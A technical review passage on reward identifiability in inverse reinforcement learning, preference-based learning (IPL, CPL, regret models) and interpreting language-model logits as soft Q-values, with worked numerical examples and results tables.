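The same thing happens in the one-step problem where the expert turns left 88 per cent of the time. If the rewards for left and right have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, unlimited data fix their difference at 2 but leave the standard deviation of their average at its prior value of 1.41. The 90 per cent interval for the reward of turning left then runs from −1.3 to 3.3. This interval contains the true value if the rewards are 2 and 0, but not if they are 7 and 5, although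 the data are the same in both cases.

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, state the general rule that once the identified quantities are known, data add nothing about the unidentified ones. A prior that links the two can still shift or narrow the distribution over the unidentified quantities. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes identify a parameter that the data alone cannot. The extra precision comes from the assumed link, which the analyst has to justify.

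An approximation can make the posterior look much narrower than it is. Variational inference uses optimisation instead of sampling to look for the closest match to the posterior within a simple family of distributions. Suppose the family treats the rewards for left and right as independent. It then can't represent the true posterior, in which the two rewards move up and down together. After 1,000 recorded choices, the best match gives each reward a standard deviation of about 0.10 instead of 1.41. The interval for left becomes 0.84 to 1.16, which excludes the true value of 2, and it keeps shrinking as data accumulate.

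### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar's method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), uses an independent family of this kind. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state-action pair, which define a normal distribution q. A second network outputs a single Q-value for each pair. Training maximises the sum, over recorded transitions, of

log π_Q(a|s) − KL(q(r|s,a) ‖ p(r)) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

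where π_Q is the softmax of the Q-values and a′ is the expert's recorded next action. The first term is the likelihood, which on its own would be behavioural cloning. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third is a Bellman-consistency term, which requires the reward computed from the Q-network to be probable under q.

The third term compensates for a likelihood that depends only on the Q-network. In a proper variational objective, as *X-KD* (2026) points out, the likelihood would depend on rewards drawn from q. This shortcut lets AVRIL avoid an inner loop, but the reward distribution keeps changing while the Q-network trains. Chan and van der Schaar prove that, with a standard normal prior and exact consistency, the KL term adds a penalty of half the squared implied reward. The centre of the distribution therefore depends on a penalty much like IQ-Learn's.

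The spread depends on λ. With a table instead of networks, a standard normal prior and deterministic transitions, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a variance of 1 − λ for a recorded pair with an implied reward of zero. The number of times the pair appears in the data cancels because it multiplies all three terms equally. A thousand demonstrations would therefore leave the same spread as one, and at λ = 1 the spread would be zero.

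AVRIL was just as sensitive to λ in the 2026 experiments. On a 3 × 3 grid, λ = 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while λ = 0.5 reduced the standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of the nine cells. Bajgar and colleagues used a version of AVRIL adapted to known dynamics, so the exact thresholds may not match the formula. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing new demonstrations.

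AVRIL is still useful for imitation. It learned from a fixed log of intensive-care records and predicted doctors' held-out decisions about ventilation and antibiotics about as well as, or better than, specialised imitation methods. In a grid world, its standard deviations were highest where the expert had rarely gone. That can help an analyst find gaps in the data, but it does not show that the intervals have the right width.

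### Q-based Variational IRL

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) learns a distribution over Q-values. Its network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding for each state-action pair, and pairs with similar embeddings have correlated Q-values. All the Q-values in a state can therefore rise or fall together, a possibility that the choices made in that state can't rule out. The inverse Bellman equation then converts the distribution over Q-values into one over rewards. This equation includes the maximum of the next state's Q-values, which is not normally distributed even though each Q-value is, so QVIRL uses a standard approximation that matches the maximum's mean and variance.

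Training minimises

−Σ log p_q(a|s) + KL(q_R ‖ p_R)

where p_q(a|s) is the softmax probability of the expert's action, averaged over the distribution of Q-values, and q_R is the resulting distribution of rewards. Because the KL term compares two distributions over rewards, it needs no separate Jacobian. Bajgar and colleagues estimate both terms with closed-form approximations. When they tried random samples instead, training became unstable.

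A standard variational objective would average the log probability, whereas QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability. This matters with large amounts of data, because a wide distribution with a high mean can predict the same choices as a narrow one. In the one-step problem with unlimited data, the true posterior puts the difference between left and right at exactly 2, but QVIRL's objective is lowest at a mean of 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.9. QVIRL can therefore remain uncertain about a value that the data determine, which is the opposite of the error that independent rewards cause.

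### Testing calibration

A 90 per cent interval is calibrated if it contains the true value 90 per cent of the time. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) defines this "expected coverage" as an average over parameters and data drawn together from the model. Bajgar and colleagues ran such a test for rewards on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each:

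| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Average log density of true reward | Return of policy for mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | −22.2 |

Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. AVRIL was clearly overconfident, even though the researchers had tuned λ in its favour. QVIRL was calibrated on this test and came close to the much slower sampler.

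The test is easier than it looks, however, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the same normal distribution that they gave the methods as a prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also achieve 90 per cent coverage. Assuming a standard deviation of 3, the prior's average log density would be −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's. With at most 25 recorded steps for 64 cells, the data contained little information about most rewards, so the test could not show whether QVIRL's intervals narrow properly as data accumulate.

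The rewards also depended only on the cell, which rules out most shaping, and the methods were given the transitions and the expert's temperature. The experiment shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well under these favourable conditions, but it barely tests the approximation along directions in reward space that the data cannot identify.

The other experiments did not measure coverage of the true reward:

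| Experiment | Measurements |
|---|---|
| AVRIL on three control tasks | Returns |
| AVRIL on intensive-care records | Agreement with recorded treatments |
| ValueWalk on three control tasks | Returns and probability of held-out expert actions |
| QVIRL on Lunar Lander, highway driving and Atari | Returns and probability of held-out expert actions |

QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. It also gave held-out expert actions a much higher probability, which is good evidence that it predicts behaviour well. But shaping changes the reward without changing these predictions or the ranking of policies, so these measurements can't test QVIRL's reward intervals in the directions that shaping moves the reward.

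A harder test would use action-dependent rewards and draw them from a different distribution than the prior. If the true state offsets varied twice as much as the prior assumed, a 90 per cent interval for an offset would contain the true value only 59 per cent of the time, even with a perfect sampler and unlimited demonstrations.

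## Learning Q-functions and advantages from human preferences

Human preferences might separate rewards that differ only by shaping, which more demonstrations can't do. In preference-based methods, people watch two segments, which are short recordings of states and actions, and pick the one they prefer. They can tell which of two backflip attempts is better even if they could never demonstrate one.

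To learn from these choices, an algorithm gives each segment a score and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the scores into probabilities:

P(person picks segment 1) = exp(score₁) / (exp(score₁) + exp(score₂))

This is the softmax applied to two segments, so the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between their scores. A segment that scores 1 higher is chosen 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 higher is chosen 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

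Most methods assume that people add up the rewards within each segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge by regret, which is how much worse a segment's decisions are than optimal ones. An action's regret is the negative of its advantage, so a segment's score becomes the sum of its advantages.

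### Two segments that the models rank differently

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game. In a simplified version, each step along a road costs 1, a step onto a coin costs nothing, and arriving at the destination pays 50. There is no discounting. An agent five steps from the destination can collect 50 − 4 = 46 at best. Suppose a person compares these two segments, which both start there:

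| | A: two steps away from the destination, the second onto a coin | B: two steps towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −1 | −2 |
| Best return from the last state | 44 | 48 |
| Regret | 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |

If people choose by adding up rewards, the model predicts they will pick A 73 per cent of the time, whereas if they judge by regret, it predicts they will pick B 95 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues collected real choices through Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that the regret model predicted them better.

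The summed-reward model assumes that people ignore where a segment ends. In another example from Knox and colleagues, it ranks a car about to crash into a wall above a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped, because only the second car has lost reward by the end of its segment. The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible when they know little about the task. It also assumes that they ignore luck, so they would consider buying a lottery ticket a mistake even if the ticket won.

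### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the summed-reward assumption but do without a reward network. Their method, IPL, uses the inverse soft Bellman operator to compute an implicit reward r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] for each step. A segment's score is the sum of these rewards, and the loss is

L(Q) = −E[log P_Q(the person's choice)] + λ E[r_Q(s,a)²]

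where P_Q is the Bradley-Terry probability. Fitting the choices alone isn't enough, because Q could imply the right preferences while describing a poor policy. IPL therefore alternates between two updates. One lowers the loss by changing Q. The other uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to move a separate value network V towards the value of the best policy. This second update can also use recordings that nobody has compared.

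The penalty keeps the Q-values from growing without limit. Adding 1 to every reward leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged, but at γ = 0.99 it raises every Q-value by 100. The value update can therefore keep raising Q, and the choices do not limit it. Without the penalty, IPL's score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on one hopper dataset and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task where a robot arm moves a can.

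Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL with real human preferences on eight simulated robot datasets. These are the results averaged over all eight:

| Method | Average score | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IPL | 79.2 | 279,000 |
| Ordinary reward network | 83.7 | 348,000 |
| Preference Transformer, a large reward model | 79.2 | 2,942,000 |
| True reward | 81.5 | not reported |

IPL matched the much larger model. It scored within 5 per cent of the ordinary reward network, or better, on six of the eight datasets, and its results varied less between runs. Most of the reward network's lead came from a single hopper dataset. The reward network scored slightly above the true reward, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a learned reward is accurate.

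Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that IPL can be less stable than training on a fixed reward, because its implicit reward and its policy both change during training. On some datasets, performance peaked early and then declined.

People can also label whole sets of demonstrations as good or bad. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) reverses IQ-Learn's objective so that undesirable demonstrations receive low implicit rewards, but the result is neither convex nor concave in Q. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) combines good and bad demonstrations, which gives a convex problem as long as the good ones have the larger weight.

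### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model. For a softmax agent, the advantage of an action equals log π(a|s), so they score a segment by the discounted sum of these log probabilities. Their method, CPL, minimises

L(π) = −E[log P_π(the person's choice)], with score = Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The Q-function has dropped out, along with the reward, the value function and the transitions. What remains is supervised learning of a single policy network. (When segments last one step and start in the same state, CPL becomes direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models.)

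Without discounting, the exponential of a segment's score is the product of its action probabilities. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.8 to each of the two actions in one segment and 0.3 to each of the two in another. The products are 0.64 and 0.09, so the model predicts that people pick the first segment with probability 0.64/0.73 ≈ 0.88.

CPL doesn't need IPL's penalty to stop a constant from drifting, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. But many policies can still fit a finite set of comparisons equally well. A second policy with products of 0.064 and 0.009 would also predict 0.88, even though it gives most of its probability to actions that nobody recorded. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing segment's score by a number below 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.68 for the first policy and only 0.40 for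 the second, so training favours the policy that stays closer to the recorded actions.

In their main experiments, Hejna and colleagues generated preferences from the regret of a fully trained agent on six robot-arm tasks, so the data matched CPL's assumption. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when it learned from direct state readings. When it learned from images, it did about as well as offline reinforcement learning with a reward network, but needed 10.2 hours of training instead of 16.5 and 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

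Results with 100 or 500 real human comparisons were less consistent:

| Dataset | Reward network | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did poorly on the second dataset because its only labeller followed rules set in advance, which may not match regret.

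### When a learned advantage serves as the reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns an estimate of the advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens when an agent trains on this estimate as if it were the reward.

Mistaking the exact advantage for a reward is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is 0, which an agent gets by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The advantage is the true reward after shaping with Φ = −V, and using it can speed up learning because the best action has the highest immediate reward.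 But the extra training is unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest advantage.

A learned advantage is riskier because comparisons between segments of equal length leave an added constant undetermined. On a plain stretch of road in the delivery game, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −0.5, which fit the same choices equally well. The agent then earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 each time it steps forward and back, so without discounting it will pace forever instead of delivering. A negative constant can make an agent end an episode that it should continue.

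Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. In 75 of them, training on the learned advantage gave a different return than directly choosing the action with the highest learned advantage. In 73 of those 75, they could predict the better approach from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy ended the episode.

In their tests, subtracting the largest value in each state removed the difference. They advise against this because it could change the optimal policies if people do judge by summed reward. They prefer to extend the segments past the end of an episode with steps that each have a reward of 0. This moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way, so some bias for or against ending the episode can remain.

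Even an exact advantage can mislead an agent if the dynamics change, as the shaped reward did in the two-room example after someone locked the door. Learning the underlying reward from regret-based choices would avoid this, but the known method must approximate the optimal advantage again whenever the candidate reward changes. Knox and colleagues consider this a research challenge for complex tasks.

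### How far comparisons reduce the shaping ambiguity

Without discounting, shaping changes a segment's summed reward by Φ(start) − Φ(end). This change is the same for two segments that share their start and end states, so comparing them can't reveal the shaping. Comparing segments with different start or end states can reveal it if people judge by summed reward.

In the two-room example, the original reward for staying is 1 in both rooms, and the shaped reward is 1 in A and 2 in B. If a person compares one step of staying in A with one step of staying in B, the predicted probability that they prefer B is 50 per cent under the original reward and 73 per cent under the shaped one. Unlimited comparisons of single steps determine the whole reward up to a constant. Comparisons of longer segments usually do too, but not always. For example, if an agent strictly alternates between day and night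 and every segment lasts two steps, adding 1 to the daytime rewards and subtracting 1 from the night-time ones changes no segment's total.

This depends on people making occasional mistakes of the kind the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the 11 were a 9. Knox and colleagues show that someone who always picks the segment with the higher summed reward gives identical answers in both cases. With Bradley-Terry noise, people would prefer 0 to 11 about 2 times in 100,000, and 0 to 9 about 12 times. Detecting that difference would take an enormous dataset and a very accurate model of human error.

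If people judge by regret, varying the start and end states does not remove the shaping ambiguity, because the probabilities of their choices depend only on advantages, which shaping leaves unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general rule that if a quantity is the same for two rewards, nothing computed from it can tell them apart. Regret-based choices therefore leave the same shaping ambiguity as demonstrations.

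Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is "identifiable", meaning that unlimited comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, and that the summed-reward model is not. The summed-reward model can fail because an unknown constant in the reward changes which policy is best when episodes vary in length. Regret-based choices are better data for learning a policy for the same environment. However, they contain less information about the reward itself than choices based on summed reward, even though the regret model seems to describe people better.

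### Separating what people want from what they expect

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third score, the summed reward plus the person's estimate of the value of the last state. In the delivery example, this score is 43 for A and 46 for B, so it gives the same prediction as regret. But when segments start in different states, the two predictions can differ, because regret also depends on the value of the starting state.

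The algorithm learns the reward r and the value estimate V as separate functions. As with the network h in AIRL, V has no Bellman target, so it can represent mistaken beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers to see it go left. An algorithm that uses the regret model and knows the true layout would infer a large reward on the left. With a separate V, the mistake goes into the value estimate and the reward stays correct.

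If a pair (r, V) reproduces a person's preferences between all finite segments, then r provably ranks long-run outcomes as the person would. This requires the person to rank segments consistently by how they expect each one to continue, and to expect the effect of the starting point to fade over time. Their beliefs about the future may be wrong.

To resolve the shaping ambiguity, the comparisons must include pairs of segments that start in different states. In a deterministic environment, shaping r and adding Φ to V changes a segment's score by Φ(start). If both segments always start in the same state, this change cancels and the ambiguity remains. Different starting states can resolve it only if people don't make allowance for a bad start. If they do, they are judging by something closer to regret, and the reward is still ambiguous.

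The score also works when people judge segments by adding up rewards, because V can then be constant. It is a more serious mistake to assume summed rewards when people judge segments by what they lead to. A chess player may prefer segments in which the opponent loses a queen because that usually leads to a win, but a summed-reward model would treat the capture as a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that even a slight confusion of this kind in a learned reward can lead to severely misaligned behaviour.

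### Judging an imperfect agent

The advantage in CPL compares actions assuming that the agent behaves optimally afterwards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that this assumption misrepresents segments from weaker agents. It defines the negative regret of an action as Q^π(s,a) − V*(s), where π is the policy that produced the segment and V* is the optimal value. If an agent takes a correct step but will then lose 10 units of reward by wandering, the optimal advantage of that step is 0, while its negative regret is −10. The method therefore labels each segment with the policy that produced it. This can improve the model of human choices only if people can tell from a short segment how the agent would continue.

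*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret model to language models, measuring the policy's log probability relative to a reference policy. It argues that regret can make learning more sample-efficient even when transitions are deterministic.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes a model in which labellers judge segments by what they expect the agent to be able to do after training. Suppose a labeller instead prefers a narrow path along a cliff because a perfect agent would cross it safely. An agent that learns this preference but still slips occasionally would do better on a longer route. The paper shows that regret-based preferences can lead to catastrophically bad policies in such cases, and it bounds the loss in terms of the gap between labellers' expectations and the agent's actual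 ability.

Researchers can also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that encourage people to follow a chosen preference model, such as summed reward or regret. Summed reward would be more informative for recovering a reward. But people can only add up rewards if they already have a good idea of what each step is worth, and in many tasks that is what researchers are using the comparisons to learn.

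## Language model logits read as Q-values

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, its network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The same formula turns Q-values into a policy, so several groups of researchers read the logits as soft Q-values and use the inverse soft Bellman operator to compute a reward for every token. If those rewards were sound, developers could use a model that had only learned to imitate text to get feedback on each step of a response.

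### Text generation as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. A response ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, and the value after that is zero. Because every response ends, researchers usually set γ to 1.

This setting is simpler than a robot or a maze. The next state is certain, so V(s′) needs no averaging, and the vocabulary is finite, so V is an exact sum. The reward for a token is

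r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

which takes one logit at the current position and all the logits at the next.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with one word and one punctuation mark. Its first logits are 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", so it writes "Yes" with probability 0.88. After either word, the logits are 1 for a full stop and 0 for an exclamation mark, so the soft value is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31. The reward is therefore 2 − 1.31 = 0.69 for "Yes" and −1.31 for "No". The response ends after the punctuation mark, so the reward for each mark equals its logit.

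*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one in this setting even without discounting, a case that the proof for IQ-Learn did not cover. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is also true of a network with random weights. They also note that the values may not change smoothly from one token to the next, because the state offsets are free.

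### What the token rewards add up to

The log probability of a token is Q(s,a) − V(s), so its reward equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). When we add up the rewards of a finished response, every soft value after the first cancels:

total reward = log probability of the response + V(prompt)

In the example, "Yes" with a full stop has a log probability of −0.44 and V(prompt) is 2.13. They add up to 1.69, which is also the sum of the two token rewards. V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, so implicit rewards rank those responses by how likely the model is to write them. Picking the response with the highest implicit reward from a hundred samples means picking the most likely of them.

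The most likely response is not always the best. If each token of a 10-token answer has probability 0.9, the answer has a log probability of −1.05. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.98 has a lower log probability, −2.02, only because it is longer.

How the total divides among the tokens depends on the state offsets. Here is what happens if we add 3 to both of the logits that follow "Yes":

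| | Probability | Reward from the original logits | Reward from the altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 88% | 0.69 | −2.31 |
| "No" | 12% | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Full stop after "Yes" | 73% | 1 | 4 |
| Exclamation mark after "Yes" | 27% | 0 | 3 |
| Whole response: "Yes" and a full stop | 64% | 1.69 | 1.69 |

The model writes the same text with the same probabilities, but 3 units of reward have moved from the first token to the second. "Yes" now has a lower reward than "No", although the model still writes "Yes" 88 per cent of the time.

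A routine software change can have a similar effect. Log probabilities are valid logits, so a program that feeds them into the softmax instead of the original logits produces identical text. But V is then zero everywhere, and each token's reward becomes the uninformative log π described earlier.

For text, shaping covers every way to divide a response's total reward among its tokens. A state contains the whole text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it. If two token rewards give every complete response the same total, then from any state, their sums over the rest of the response differ by an amount that doesn't depend on how the text continues. That amount is a potential, and the two rewards differ by exactly the corresponding shaping.

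Credit assignment means working out which tokens made a response good or bad. One reward function might give 1 at the end of a correct solution. Another might give 1 at the decisive step and subtract it if a later mistake spoils the answer. A softmax agent behaves identically under both, so we can't tell from its choices which one it has.

### Direct preference optimisation as Q-learning

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences has two stages. First, an explicit reward model learns from people's comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model as it was before this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. At temperature 1,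 it applies the Bradley-Terry model to the score

log π(response) − log π_ref(response)

The original derivation treats a whole response as one action, but Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss token by token. The penalty adds log π_ref to the reward, so the Bellman equation becomes Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′). Solving for r and summing over the response's tokens gives the score above plus V(prompt), which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore fits a Q-function whose rewards explain the comparisons, without the further loop of reinforcement learning used in Inverse Preference Learning.

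They also show that DPO can represent any token reward up to shaping, because every reward has a shaped version that equals the log ratio of the two models:

log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

DPO still cannot discover the true r, because the comparisons depend only on totals and many token rewards have the same totals. The log ratio is better determined, because shaping leaves it unchanged. It measures how much a token improves the prospects of the response. For example, if the only reward comes at the end and a wrong step lowers the soft value from 0.9 to 0.2, that step has a log ratio of −0.7. DPO can therefore assign credit in the sense of an advantage. Rafailov and colleagues report some credit assignment of this kind. They also got better responses from a DPO model with beam search, which extends several of the most likely partial responses at once.

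With limited data, even the log ratios of single tokens are uncertain. One comparison constrains only the difference between the two responses' summed log ratios, and training could put most of that difference on a single token. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) similarly objects that a loss on whole responses does not model preferences between partial ones. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a maths solution in which DPO gave high scores to line breaks but not to important numbers. We can't judge from one example how common this is, but the loss does little to prevent it.

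### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to give high probability to the tokens of example responses, which is behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that this is the same as maximising IQ-Learn's objective with γ = 1 and no penalty on the reward. They conclude that fine-tuning learns a reward for every token as well as a policy.

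The proof uses the same cancellation that Kang used to reach the opposite conclusion, that IQ-Learn without its penalty learns only a policy. Kang's reading is better, because the data can affect the state offsets only through how the network generalises. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* also treats pretraining and fine-tuning as behavioural cloning, and argues for explicit reward models.

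A second theorem in *Beyond Imitation* bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy divided by μ, which measures how sharply the penalty curves. The equivalence with fine-tuning holds only when there is no penalty, which makes μ zero and the bound infinite. A squared penalty makes the bound finite, but the proof then measures the error relative to a reward of zero everywhere, whatever the demonstrations contain.

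The practical method starts from log π, which is a shaped version of any reward that explains the fine-tuned model. Log probabilities are never positive, so training on them favours short responses. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

They then train the model further with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each token according to the reward that follows it.

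The shaping argument does not cover r̂, because log π_half depends on the token as well as the state. r̂ rewards a rise in probability during the second half of fine-tuning. A token that went from 1 to 2 per cent gets 0.69, while one that went from 50 to 90 per cent gets 0.59. If a penalty keeps the new policy near the fine-tuned model, the best policy for r̂ moves further in the direction of fine-tuning. That could well improve a model even if r̂ is not the reward behind the demonstrations.

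Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example responses and used the same prompts for the reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then judged each new model's responses against those of the fine-tuned model. These are the win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where 50 per cent means no improvement:

| Model | r̂ for each token | Total of r̂ given at the end | log π for each token |
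|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

The full method clearly helped, but the reward that the theory supports, shown in the last column, brought no real gain. With that reward, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 11 of 12 cases across this and two other benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the bias towards short responses. Whatever the cause, the improvement depended on the comparison with the checkpoint.

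They take the gap between the first two columns as evidence of better credit assignment. But the two versions make the same update in expectation, because a token can't affect reward that came before it. Leaving out that earlier reward makes training less noisy, which could explain the gap even if the rewards assigned to individual tokens were poor.

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) rewrite inverse soft Q-learning as maximum likelihood plus a temporal-difference penalty. This penalty, which plain fine-tuning lacks, links the values at neighbouring positions. Such a penalty can determine the state offsets, but as with IQ-Learn, it does so by favouring some rewards over others that fit equally well.

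### Rewards in pretrained logits

In 2025, Yi-Chen Li and colleagues went further and argued that language models already contain a usable "endogenous" reward. According to *Beyond Imitation*, they extract rewards for whole sentences, often from models already tuned to follow instructions. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument for pretrained models. It shows that next-token prediction has the same objective as a form of IRL from fixed data, and concludes that the logits are the Q-function that this form of IRL would learn. That objective is again the log-likelihood, so it does not determine the state offsets either.

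They state the shaping theorem, then argue that the softmax removes this ambiguity because the model must normalise its probabilities at every step. On this view, the recovered reward is the unique smallest one that fits the data.

The yes-or-no example contradicts this. The probabilities add up to 1 with both the original and the altered logits. For "Yes" and a full stop, the squared token rewards add up to 1.5 with the original logits and 21.4 with the altered ones, so the two rewards can't both be the smallest. Normalisation determines V once we have the logits, but it doesn't constrain the level of the logits.

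Training doesn't determine the level either. The paper derives the gradient for each logit, which is proportional to the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the data. Both quantities add up to 1 over the vocabulary, so the gradients add up to zero. If every logit were a separate entry in a table, the average logit at each position would stay at its starting value throughout training. In a real network, positions share weights, so the averages move, but only as a side effect of fitting the probabilities.

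The LC-ERD method doesn't need the uniqueness claim. It samples 64 solutions to a problem, keeps those that pass a check of the final answer, and combines their logits into a consensus distribution. It then adds a shaping term to the endogenous reward. The soft values cancel, which leaves

R(s,a) = log π_base(a|s) + β[D(s) − γD(s′)]

where D(s) is the KL divergence between the current policy and the consensus, and β is a weight. The state offsets of the pretrained logits have no effect on this reward.

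Using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Chen, Jiang and colleagues report these success rates on MATH, a set of competition problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Method | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.2% | 64.2% |
| DPO | 48.5% | 66.8% |
| Endogenous reward alone | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| LC-ERD | 65.2% | 82.4% |

LC-ERD's lead is weak evidence about pretrained logits, because the answer check adds outside information about which solutions are right. A second loss trains the model's logits directly to match those of the consensus, which amounts to supervised learning from checked solutions. None of the ablations removes only the answer check. The paper's "logic consistency score" rises from 48.1 to 91.2, but it measures agreement with the same kind of consensus that the method uses as a training target.

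The third row is more relevant, and its gain of 7.7 points on MATH is substantial, but a reward that ranks responses by likelihood can raise accuracy without containing any knowledge of what makes an answer good. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60 per cent of the time, and each answer has only one wording. Training it to prefer its most likely response raises its accuracy on that question to 100 per cent. If the right answer has a probability of 30 per cent and a wrong one has 50 per cent, the same training lowers accuracy to zero. The method helps overall when the most likely answer is usually right. Chen, Jiang and colleagues themselves criticise endogenous rewards for favouring statistical likelihood over logical truth.

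### Whether the network selects a useful reward

Defenders of these rewards can reply that a real network, unlike a table, computes each token's logit by multiplying an internal representation of the text by a vector for that token. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the representation has dimensions, so the network may be unable to raise every logit at one position by exactly 3. In that case, the offsets are a by-product of what the network has learned about the text and might contain useful information.

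This is possible, but it would depend on the particular network. Adding an internal unit that feeds equally into every logit would allow any offset without changing the output text. We therefore need experiments to find out whether existing models' offsets are any good.

One simple test is to compare token rewards that include the model's own soft values with rewards that leave them out, and an ablation in *Beyond Imitation* comes close to this. Adding the soft values back lowered win rates by about 2 to 9 points across the four models and three benchmarks. The researchers describe the values as noisy. The experiment measures how well the rewards work for training, not whether they identify the right tokens, but it doesn't support the idea that pretraining selects a helpful split.

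In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared how well two kinds of reward model carry over to new responses. Implicit reward models compute a score from the language model's own probabilities, while explicit ones add a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation into a score. The two can share the same data, loss and language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implicit models often did worse than the explicit ones when the tokens in the responses differed from those in training, and also on responses like those in training.

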